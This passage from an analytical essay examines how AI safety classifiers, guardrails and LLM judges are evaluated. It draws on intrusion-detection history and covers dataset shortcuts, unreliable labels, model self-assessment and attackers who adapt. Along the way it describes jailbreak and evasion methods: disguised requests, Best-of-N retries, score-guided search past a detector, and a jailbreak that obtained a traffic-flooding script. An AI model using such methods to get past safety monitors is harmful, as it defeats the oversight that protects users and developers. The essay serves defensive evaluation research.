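If $q$ is 5%, that chance is about 92%, so even a weak classifier would probably flag something. But if the attacker has split the work into steps that all look harmless, $q$ may be no higher than the false-positive rate. If $q$ is 0.05%, the chance is about 2.5%, the same as for an innocent user's session of that length. A developer can't tell from a high TPR on single harmful prompts which of these cases applies. The second case is one reason Anthropic retains traffic for 30 days.

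BELLS and the MLCommons benchmark cover only single prompts, but some benchmarks for AI agents use longer tasks. Maple and colleagues mention WASP, which records separately whether an attack diverted a web agent and whether the attacker achieved their goal. However, WASP tests prompt injection, so it doesn't cover a user who directs an agent through a long intrusion.

Threat reports can't simply replace the benchmarks. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", and a test set built from them would leave out whatever its monitoring missed. The cases also provide little evidence about its newest safeguards, because only one involved the Fable or Mythos models. Nobody outside the developers knows the real proportions of different kinds of misuse, and the developers probably have only a rough idea, so nobody can yet choose good values of $w_k$ for a safety benchmark.

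### When an unrealistic attack is still a fair test

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that realism doesn't matter for a claim about the worst case. The worst-case detection rate is

$$\min_k \mathrm{TPR}_k$$

and the proportions $w_k$ don't appear in it. If a developer claims that a classifier stops every jailbreak in some class, one attack from that class that gets through refutes the claim, however strange it looks. An attacker who learns of it can use it too. The failure of some BELLS products on simple encodings is a real weakness on this view, even if hardly anyone had been using encodings.

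The reply works only if a real attacker could use the attack and it would produce something harmful. BELLS tested only inputs, so it didn't check whether a guarded model could read each encoded request or would have answered it. If no guarded model can decode a request, missing it does no harm.

It also works only when the attack succeeds. If a classifier catches all eleven MLCommons techniques, that shows only that those versions of the techniques fail against it. It might still miss other attacks, or an attack that someone revises after seeing it blocked. Stale attacks are a serious fault in a test used to claim that a system passes, because the system is most likely to catch them.

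The reply also doesn't justify using the test to estimate how much misuse a classifier will stop, or to rank classifiers. On the BELLS figures, if 90% of harmful prompts were jailbreaks, LLM Guard would catch about 72% of all harmful prompts and Mistral Large about 67%. If half were jailbreaks, LLM Guard would catch 40% and Mistral Large 76%. The better choice therefore depends on the share of harmful prompts that are jailbreaks, which can't be learned from the test. Intrusion detection researchers could have defended KDD Cup 99 as a stress test in the same way, but they mostly used it to report average accuracy and rank detectors, where the proportions mattered a great deal.

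## Whether the classifier learned the attack or the dataset

A detector can score well by recognising where an item came from, without learning anything about attacks. If a researcher takes the attacks from one source and the benign items from another, any trace of the source predicts the label. Such a trace is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the researcher collected the data. In operation, attacks and benign items arrive through the same channel, so the shortcut stops working.

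### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that they thought "could not possibly work". It examined only one byte of each packet that opens a connection, and ignored all other packets. During training on attack-free traffic, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During testing, it raised an alarm when a value it had not recorded appeared, unless another such value had appeared in the previous 60 seconds.

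The best version read the third byte of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms.

The simulated traffic explains this success. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 such addresses on a real university server. An unfamiliar address was therefore a good sign of an attack in the simulation, even on a public web server, where new visitors should be normal.

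Another version read the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Most background packets arrived with a value of 254 or 127, while packets from several unrelated attacks arrived with 253 or 126. Mahoney and Chan thought the values differed because Lincoln Laboratory had generated the attacks and the background on different physical machines. The attack packets had presumably passed through one more router. This version detected 24 attacks with four false alarms, although the value had nothing to do with what the attacks did.

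Mahoney and Chan then mixed the recordings with an equal number of hours of traffic from the university server. The version that read addresses now found no attacks, and the version that read time-to-live values found five, with 43 false alarms. They also tested five serious detectors, including LERAD, which learns rules about connections. At 100 false alarms, LERAD found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic.

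They also judged whether each of LERAD's detections made sense, given how the attack worked. Of the 57 lost detections, 33 did not make sense and were probably due to artifacts of the simulation. The other 24 looked legitimate. LERAD probably lost many of these because real traffic is more varied, so more false alarms competed with them. The judgements were partly subjective, and all the real traffic came from one server. That traffic also contained some real attacks, which may have hidden a few of the simulated ones.

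### Newer datasets, different faults

The KDD Cup 99 dataset came from the same series of recordings, but Tavallaee and colleagues concluded that it had escaped these particular artifacts because its 41 features left out the fields concerned. It had a different problem. About 78% of its training records were repeats, and many researchers drew both their training and their test data from that file. A distinct attack record appeared about 15 times on average. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of records to training, the chance that a test record with 14 other copies has at least one of them in the training data is

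$$1 - 0.2^{14} \approx 1$$

A classifier could therefore do well on most attacks by memorizing them. But repeats were not the only reason for high scores. Tavallaee and colleagues trained each of their 21 classifiers on only 50,000 records, yet all 21 correctly labelled 94% of the distinct records in the file.

CICIDS2017, the dataset that Sharafaldin and colleagues built to replace such data, had new faults. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced one to the software that divided the traffic into connections. A connection closes properly when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the software ended it at the first signal and recorded the few leftover packets as a separate connection with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Their features differed between attack tools, so a classifier could learn to recognise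 the tool from packets that contained no attack.

The botnet examples contained a clearer shortcut. Infected machines tried to contact their controller, which rejected about two attempts in three. The dataset labelled all these attempts as botnet traffic, and the classifier learned to identify botnets by the packets that signal a rejected connection. In operation, it would flag ordinary failed connections and might miss a botnet whose connections succeeded.

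Engelen and colleagues repaired the connections and separated the empty attempts from the real attacks. The share of botnet connections that their classifier caught then rose from 45% to 99%, so the faults had made the detector look worse on this attack. But the researchers had moved the rejected attempts into the benign class, and the classifier now relied partly on the absence of rejection packets. The higher score may therefore still be partly due to how they built the data.

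For one attack that overloads web servers, the scores hardly changed after the repair, but the classifier began to use the time between packets, which is relevant to how the attack works. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have missed this change. Overall accuracy was 99% in every version of the dataset.

*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of inspection to other datasets. "Bad smells" are signs of poor design, such as highly repetitive data. Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), builds on that work. It reviews more than 40 papers from leading conferences, examines four cases in depth, and reports that dataset artifacts could degrade classification accuracy by over 90%. By Flood's measure, the standard intrusion datasets are also less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields,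 which would make high scores on them less impressive. Newer datasets may have the same problems, since *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) found that many of them remain largely unanalysed.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers who train safety classifiers often combine public collections of attacks with public collections of ordinary prompts. Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* tests how much this practice inflates the classifiers' scores. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The benign prompts included general instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

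Fomin trained probes on the internal activations of four language models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The main probe used logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the combined data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Each dataset had prompts in both the training and the test data, so a probe could improve its score by recognising the dataset.

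Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this. After merging two datasets that shared a task, Fomin had 17 and proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside one dataset.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been set aside once.

If $D_i$ is the dataset set aside, $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained on everything else, the result for that dataset is

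$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = M\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\ D_i\right)$$

Here $M$ is any measure the researcher chooses. Accuracy can be calculated for every dataset, but AUROC needs both attacks and benign prompts. Many of the datasets had only one kind, so Fomin calculated AUROC from the pooled scores of all 17 rounds.

| Guarded model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
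| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe ranked an attack below a benign prompt in about 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% with datasets left out. Pooling scores from seventeen separately trained probes may explain part of this increase, because the probes can use different scales. A score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.8 from another, and the best threshold did vary widely between rounds.

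But pooling can't explain the drops within single datasets. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when other Mosscap prompts were in the training data and 79.4% when they were not. Leaving the Enron emails, which are all benign, out of the training data raised the FPR on them from 0.8% to 17.4%. The size of the drop was hard to predict, as one mixed dataset lost 25 percentage points and another lost about one. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

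### Why single-class datasets invite shortcuts

Six of the 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. Together they supplied about 61% of the prompts, and for all of these the source determines the label. A source can be easy to recognise. Every prompt in Mosscap, for example, came with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) about guarding a secret password. A probe could learn to treat those instructions as a sign of an attack, although an innocent user of the same service would have them too.

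The published sizes of the datasets are enough to calculate how far this could take a classifier. Suppose it recognised every prompt's source perfectly, knew what share of each dataset was malicious, and knew nothing else. If dataset $d$ has $n_d$ of the $N$ prompts and a share $p_d$ of them are malicious, the best accuracy it could reach is

$$\sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\max\left(p_d,\ 1-p_d\right) \approx 0.90$$

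A classifier that gave every prompt from dataset $d$ the score $p_d$ would have an AUROC of about 0.97. It would look excellent in cross-validation, and better than the actual probe did on datasets left out of training, even though it couldn't tell an attack from a benign prompt within any dataset.

The information needed for this was largely available to the probes. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. With the raw activations behind the AUROC of 0.912, accuracy was 89.1%. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

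None of this proves that the probes relied on the source. A 12.5-point gap also remained on five datasets that mixed attacks and benign prompts in more balanced proportions, so single-class datasets can't fully explain it. Mixed datasets may have their own shortcuts, for example if their creators wrote the attacks and the benign prompts in different styles.

### Trying to remove the shortcuts

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin checked how far the weight of each autoencoder feature changed when a dataset left the training data. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

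$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature mattered about equally whichever dataset was missing. A low value means its importance depended on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Six of those 14 depended on Mosscap. A cut-off of 0.3 would have given seven features, and 0.7 would have given 28.

With datasets left out, deleting these 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. If they had caused the gap, the change should have been larger. Fomin suggests that other features carried the same information, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

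*When Benchmarks Lie* also reports seven attempts at a general fix. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training a network so that a second network could not tell which dataset a prompt came from. The best attempt raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, though more tuning might have improved on this.

The most revealing attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset directions also raised detection by 21 points on a set of prompt injections in emails and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to identify some attacks, which makes sense because datasets differ partly in the attacks they contain.

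The same overlap makes the gap hard to interpret, because leaving out a dataset removes both its quirks and its real attacks from the training data. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. When Fomin left out all the harmful-request datasets, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. Some of that loss may have occurred because a probe needs examples of harmful requests to recognise them. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that could benefit from doubts about existing guardrails, but the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

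### New prompts and new sources

Another way to look for shortcuts is to test a finished classifier on prompts that it can't have seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this with ten public guardrail models, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All ten models were less accurate on the new prompts, and the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

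These accuracies are misleading because about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if it detected attacks equally well in both. Young also reports each guardrail's overall accuracy on benign prompts. If that accuracy was the same in both sets, we can estimate the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught.

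| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

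The proportions explain nearly all of LlamaGuard's drop in accuracy, but very little of Qwen3Guard's. They also cast doubt on Young's suggestion that a small gap indicates that a guardrail generalizes well. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only about half the attacks in either set.

The three best guardrails did much worse on the new prompts. They may have been trained on the public ones, or learned the usual style of a jailbreak, but the new prompts were also harder by design. Most hid the request behind a plausible business or research purpose, and some resembled ordinary workplace questions. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination, and that whoever writes new prompts may favour styles they expect to succeed. A better test would use new prompts in the same styles as the public ones, so that the two sets differed only in novelty.

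Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) came closer to that in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They compared 15 defences and trained four of them on one group of public datasets. They tested these four on unused prompts from the same datasets and on prompts from other public datasets. Attacks made up 16% of one test and 3.5% of the other, so the table gives false positive rates, calculated from the paper's figures, instead of precision.

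| Classifier | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, new sources | TPR, same sources | TPR, new sources | FPR, same sources | FPR, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.951 | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

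DeBERTa still caught 91% of the attacks from new sources, but its false positive rate was about seven times as high, an increase largely not reflected in its AUROC.

The random forest is the closest equivalent to the one-byte detector. It classified prompts only by which words and punctuation marks they contained, ignoring order, and still reached an AUROC of 0.990 on familiar sources. Words can be real evidence of harm, unlike a packet's time-to-live value, so this score doesn't prove that the forest learned a shortcut, but it does show that a classifier can do well on the test with very little understanding of a prompt. On new sources, the forest missed about 60% of attacks.

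The defences that Zizzo and colleagues did not train offer a rough check on whether the new sources were harder. The three with AUROCs for both tests all scored higher on the new sources. Protect AI's detector, for example, went from 0.569 to 0.772. Harder prompts alone therefore probably do not explain the drops in the table. The check is rough because several other defences caught a smaller share of the attacks from the new sources, and there were only 376 such attacks.

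### How closely the faults match

The cause looks much the same in both fields. Lincoln Laboratory ran its attacks and its background traffic on different machines, and many safety researchers take their attacks and benign prompts from different datasets. In both cases, a detector can classify items by their origin instead of their content, and an ordinary train-test split would not reveal this.

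The damage appears smaller for safety classifiers. The best one-byte detector found nothing once real traffic was present, whereas the probe on Llama kept an AUROC of 0.912 on unseen datasets, so it must have learned something about attacks in general. It was still far from usable, because at its default threshold it caught 71% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. That false-positive rate would overwhelm any service where attacks are rare.

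The evidence that shortcuts caused the problem is also weaker. Mahoney and Chan could identify a packet field, suggest why it differed, and show that particular detections vanished when real traffic masked the difference. Nobody has yet done this for the prompt datasets, and deleting the most suspicious features had almost no effect. One can be fairly confident that cross-validation on combined public datasets overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere, but much less confident about how much of the overstatement comes from shortcuts and how much from genuinely new attacks.

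The criticism applies most directly to academic classifiers trained on combined public datasets. It applies less to the system of Sharma and colleagues, because the same language model wrote both the harmful and the harmless examples, which should leave fewer clues to an example's source. Relying on any remaining clues would also not have helped the classifier when Sharma and colleagues tested it on real users' conversations and against red-teamers.

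## Who decides what counts as an attack

Even a dataset without shortcuts can give misleading results if its labels are wrong. Sommer and Paxson wanted the true labels to come from a mechanism unrelated to the detector under test. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, and the people or software labelling the test data also label 10% of the attacks as benign. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the detector appears to catch 90% of attacks, which is correct. If both miss the same attacks, the detector appears to catch all of them, even though the labels are just as accurate as in the first case.

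Intrusion detection researchers who launched their own attacks knew which traffic belonged to an attack, though the rejected botnet connections in CICIDS2017 showed that such labels can still be wrong. A safety researcher who takes a prompt from a jailbreak collection knows roughly what its writer wanted, but someone still has to decide whether the model's answer was harmful.

### Policies differ and change

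What counts as an attack depends partly on what an organisation allows, and Sommer and Paxson noted that organisations seldom write this down precisely. A site might tolerate file sharing if the volume stays low and nobody distributes inappropriate material, which gives a developer little guidance on what to detect.

AI developers write more detailed rules, but the rules still vary. Anthropic gives the public Fable 5.1 stricter safeguards than the restricted Mythos 5.1, so it may want to block a cybersecurity request from one user and answer the same request from another. The rules also change quickly. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had loosened its biology blocks while still barring dual-use work such as virology. In September, Anthropic decided to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source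 code. If a researcher had labelled a test set by the June rules, some of its "attacks" would have been permitted requests by September.

The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By this definition, blocking a virologist's legitimate question is not a false positive if Anthropic meant to block the whole subject. The definition is reasonable for testing whether a classifier follows its rules, but the resulting false positive rate doesn't measure how many legitimate users the classifier obstructs. A developer could lower that rate by widening the range of things it intends to block, without letting any more requests through.

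A request can also break the rules even when the user means no harm, and a user who does mean harm may get an answthat doesn't work. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) therefore recommend scoring the request separately from the answer, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether what an AI agent built is dangerous. They also advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before starting. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. When they gave models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of cases and the two best closed models in less than 1%. With a somewhat different definition of a violation, the 44% figure might change, but there would probably still be a large gap between the models.

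### Where the labels come from

Human readers are usually the most independent source of labels, though their answers depend on what researchers ask them. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that had counted as harmful, only three met a stricter standard.

People also can't read much of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms in that period. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to label past traffic, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 62 of these, plus 30 random transcripts from red-teaming.

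Reading flagged transcripts helps estimate how many flags are correct, but it can't reveal what the model missed. Reading random unflagged transcripts could reveal misses in principle, but misuse is too rare for this to be practical. If another 1,200 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, a reader would have to read about 110,000 random exchanges to expect to find one.

Developers can avoid most of this reading by generating examples from a written policy, as Sharma and colleagues did. The label comes from the instruction to the generating model. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes a similar method for teams that have almost no real attacks to learn from. A model generates harmful prompts across a range of goals and disguises, and an automated judge checks the labels. Generating examples this way is inexpensive and keeps the labels close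 to the policy. But if the generating model treats a dangerous technique as routine, it may leave the technique out or use it in a harmless example. A classifier trained on those examples would learn the same mistake, and a judge built on a similar model would probably not catch it.

Language models also judge answers in tests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's detectors are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and its models grade Claude's answers in safety tests, with human review as a check. In red-teaming, Anthropic has graded answers with a rubric based on an unguarded model's answers, so the rubric can contain that model's technical errors.

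A judge that shares a detector's errors can make a safeguard look worse as well as better. In a small study by Abdulkadir (2025), *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, one classifier both blocked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model and decided which attacks had succeeded. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the measurements would share any blind spot. The jailbreak success rate fell only from 98% to 90%, although using the same classifier for both jobs should have made the filter look nearly perfect. The filter replaced any answer that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, so many of the remaining "successes" were probably refusals. The classifier scored the prompt and the answer together, and an alarming prompt may have been enough for it to call the exchange harmful.

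### How judges perform on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges remain reliable when a model is under attack. Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary answers, but attacks can produce garbled or evasive text, and different models write differently. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five attack methods, one of which was simply asking. An existing judge, StrongREJECT, selected the answers that looked harmful. Hired labellers then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers checked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with the labellers on 95%.

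The human raters considered only 1,437 (22%) of the answers harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of those it had picked out. The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, apparently because two percentages were swapped.

The researchers then tried four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of which the human raters had labeled harmful. On average, the judges were right slightly more than half the time. The judge that comes with HarmBench correctly classified about 45% of one Llama model's answers to direct requests and about 58% of a Gemma model's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's answers, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

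The comparison with a coin flip is a little unfair because StrongREJECT had already classified every one of these answers as harmful. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT on these answers would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, even if it correctly classified the many plain refusals that the filter had removed. The results are stronger evidence that judges make the same mistakes. One judge was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong, and another's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the other judges' failures would have made no difference. A majority vote wouldn't fix the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

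These errors can greatly inflate an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ tries is

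$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at one in 10,000 and $n$ at 10,000, the chance of at least one false success is about 63%, even if the model never complies. With $f$ at one in 1,000 and the same $n$, a false success is almost certain. The researchers corrected for such errors by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

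The study doesn't measure how often judges miss harmful answers, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed. This is a serious gap for anyone using a judge to test a safeguard. The raters scored whether the model complied but not whether its instructions would work, so even the 22% may include useless answers. The four judges were specialised models, some fairly old, and current frontier models may well do better.

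There is a little evidence that AI judges agree on whether an attack succeeded. In Owiredu-Ashley (2026), *ADVERSA*, an automated attacker pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models then scored each answer from 1 to 5. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges gave the answer at least a 4 each time. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat (1) or acknowledged the topic and perhaps offered an alternative (2), which doesn't affect whether an attack counts as successful.

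Fifteen conversations are too few to establish that these judges are reliable, and no human labels confirmed their scores. Each model also judged its own answers, and Owiredu-Ashley had too little data to tell whether this biased the results. The judges had an easier task than a deployed classifier because they knew the harmful goal in advance. One successful attack obtained a script for flooding a server with traffic. All three judges gave it a 5, but a network engineer might want much the same script to test their own equipment. The judges' agreement shows that the model did what the attacker asked, but it can't establish that a real request for such a script would be an attack.

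### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic now also asks the guarded model for a label. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computing because the system reuses the intermediate results it stored when processing the conversation.

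On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a language model given written instructions about what to flag. Given how Anthropic builds its detectors, this one was probably a Claude model too.

The 78% therefore measures agreement with another classifier, and the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be quite different. Suppose that the stronger classifier's flags are all correct and that it catches a share $c$ of harmful conversations. If self-assessment catches a share $m$ of the ones the stronger classifier misses, then

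$$\mathrm{TPR} = 0.78\,c + m\,(1-c)$$

If the stronger classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the rest, the true TPR is about 70%. If the stronger classifier catches only half, the true TPR is 39% if self-assessment catches none of the rest and 89% if it catches all of them. The reported figure is compatible with all three results, and further testing against the same reference could not reveal misuse that both the stronger classifier and self-assessment miss.

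The FPR has a similar problem, because a conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive even if it is real misuse. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 10,000 others. If 100 of the others were real misuse, correcting their labels would lower the FPR only from 1% to 0.99%. Anthropic would learn much more from those 100 conversations than from the change in the rate, but it would have to find them first.

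Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. These discoveries are arguably better evidence for the method than the 78%, since a system that only reproduced existing detectors' flags could not have found anything new. They don't give a detection rate, though, because nobody knows how much misuse remains unfound.

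O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude is asked to report misuse right after producing the answer itself. A prompt that fooled Claude is still in Claude's context when it assesses the conversation, while a separate classifier may understand less but has not necessarily been fooled. The agreement rate doesn't settle this, because successful jailbreaks are probably a small part of what the stronger classifier flags, so self-assessment could miss most of them with little effect on the average.

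How much the lack of independence matters depends on what Anthropic uses the labels for. Self-assessment is a poor source of labels for testing whether Claude's refusals work, because the same weakness could affect both the labels and the refusals. It is probably a better check on the separate classifiers, which don't share Claude's view of the whole conversation. O'Shei expects organisations to use both self-assessment and fixed controls that the model can't bypass by arguing.

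### Whether readable text closes the semantic gap

The semantic gap may be narrower for safety classifiers than for network alerts. A reviewer can usually read a flagged conversation and compare it with a written policy, whereas an analyst who learns that an office computer sent 30 gigabytes to an unfamiliar server still has to find out what it sent and why. Self-assessment also provides the kind of harm and a reason, which is much of what Sommer and Paxson found missing from anomaly detection.

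This advantage is real for judging whether an exchange breaks the developer's rules, but smaller for judging what the user intends or whether the answer would help the user. The request for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus was easy to read, but a reviewer without training in virology could easily have taken it for routine science.

A written explanation can also make the labels less independent of the model. The model that raised the flag also wrote the explanation, so a hurried reviewer who reads only that may repeat the model's mistake. Reviewers could avoid this by labelling a sample of conversations, including some the model did not flag, before they see its verdict, but this would take them much more time.

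## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Even with accurate labels and realistic attacks, a static test leaves out the attacker who changes a failed request and tries again.

### Average and worst-case success

Let $v(a,q)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $q$ past the detector, and 0 if it doesn't. A static test takes a fixed set of attacks $S$ and a set of requests $Q$, and reports the average:

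$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|Q|}\sum_{a \in S}\sum_{q \in Q} v(a,q)$$

A worst-case claim concerns the best attack that an attacker can find. This depends on the attacker's budget $B$, such as the number of attempts or the computing time, and on their access $K$, meaning what they can learn about the detector. If $A(B,K)$ is the set of attacks within their reach, the worst case is

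$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(B,K) = \max_{a \in A(B,K)} \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} v(a,q)$$

In this version, the attacker looks for one attack that works on many requests, like a universal jailbreak. An attacker who can prepare a separate attack for each request does at least as well.

Suppose there are 500 ways to disguise a request, and the detector always blocks 499 of them and never blocks the other. Testing every disguise gives an ASR of 0.2%. Testing 100 disguises chosen at random has an 80% chance of missing the one that works, which would give an ASR of zero. But an attacker who finds that disguise can use it for every request, so the worst-case ASR is 100%.

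The example also shows why a claim of worst-case robustness means little unless the developer states both the attacker's budget and the attacker's access. An attacker who tries the disguises in random order, and learns only whether each attempt was blocked, has a 2% chance of success within ten attempts and a 50% chance within 250. If the detector also returned a score that let the attacker rule out half of the remaining disguises each time, the attacker would always succeed within nine attempts.

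### Evasion research before 2010

Intrusion detection researchers had studied evasion for more than a decade before Sommer and Paxson wrote their critique. A NIDS reads copies of packets sent to another machine and has to predict what that machine will do with them. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed that the prediction can be wrong, because the two machines may run different software or sit at different points on the network. An attacker could exploit this to make the detector and the target interpret the same traffic differently. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried.

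The weakness came from having one program interpret input meant for another, not from machine learning, since those systems mostly matched fixed patterns. Safety classifiers are in a similar position, because a small classifier may fail to decode a disguised request that the larger model it guards can decode. A probe is probably less exposed to this, since it works on the guarded model's activations.

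In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied anomaly detectors that run on a single computer. These detectors record the sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system and flag unfamiliar sequences. In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges the attack so that its sequence looks normal. Wagner and Soto modified an existing exploit so that pH, a published detector, did not flag it. They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked, because the code of any widely used detector would probably leak.

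They also criticised the usual test of a detector, which was whether it caught attacks that were popular at the time. Security against an attacker who adapts is "much harder to measure". They expected that if a detector became widespread, attackers would learn to evade it routinely.

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, automated this kind of adaptation for network traffic. Given a detector and an attack, their method altered the attack so that its statistics resembled those of normal packets. They proved that finding the best possible match is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But an attacker only needs a match close enough to stay below the detector's threshold, and standard solvers and a simple search found such matches. Fogla and Lee intended their method to help defenders evaluate and improve their own detectors,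 so it resembles later automated red-teaming.

### The two premises behind the discount

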